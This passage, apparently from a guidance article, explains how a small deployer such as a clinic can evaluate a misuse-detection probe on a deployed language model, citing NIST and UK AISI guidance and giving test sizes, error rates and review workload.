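Official guidance supports this general approach but doesn't give the company a procedure to copy. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, concludes that tests before release mostly happen in controlled environments that can't account for real-world dynamics, and that developers and deployers need to repeat testing after deployment. It describes validated methods for doing so as at an early stage and leaves several questions open, including how often to monitor.

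The most relevant guidance on safeguards comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, and AISI provides a template to help developers of the most capable models apply them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measurements and limits would let someone base a decision on the results, and works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A hospital that adopts someone else's probe can use this structure, but it has different data and far fewer staff than the developers for whom AISI wrote the template.

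Other guidance on testing has a different scope. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts, explicitly excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

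### A minimum version for small deployers

A small deployer may not have 420 hours of expert time, but its lower traffic makes some of the requirements easier to meet. At a clinic that receives 500 requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1%, which would overwhelm the company, produces five false alarms a day, or 25 minutes of review. The clinic can therefore test for a 1% limit instead of 0.1%, which takes about 300 harmless requests rather than 3,000.

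| Test with the probe unchanged | Example result | What it supports, at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random recent requests | none flagged | a false-positive rate of at most 1% |
| 50 hard negatives from staff | 5 flagged | 3–22% of such requests flagged |
| 30 harmful requests from at least two writers | 27 caught | detection of 73–98% of requests like these |
| Two weeks of shadow deployment | about 70 alarms | the review workload to expect |

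This takes about 35 hours, assuming the same times per request as before and four hours for the labelling rules. The clinic should also run a prompted language model on the 80 difficult requests, because at this volume it may be able to afford one for all its traffic and not need a probe. The clinic should send alarms to a person rather than block users, and repeat the first three tests after every model update.

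The minimum version leaves much unknown. Thirty requests are too few to compare types of harm, and the clinic won't have separate results for languages or long documents unless it collects those examples. The requests it writes may not resemble what a dangerous user would type, and without red-teaming it won't know how well the classifier works against users who adapt. Live traffic won't fill these gaps quickly. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the clinic will receive a harmful request every 20 days, and its staff will review about 100 false alarms for each harmful request they see.
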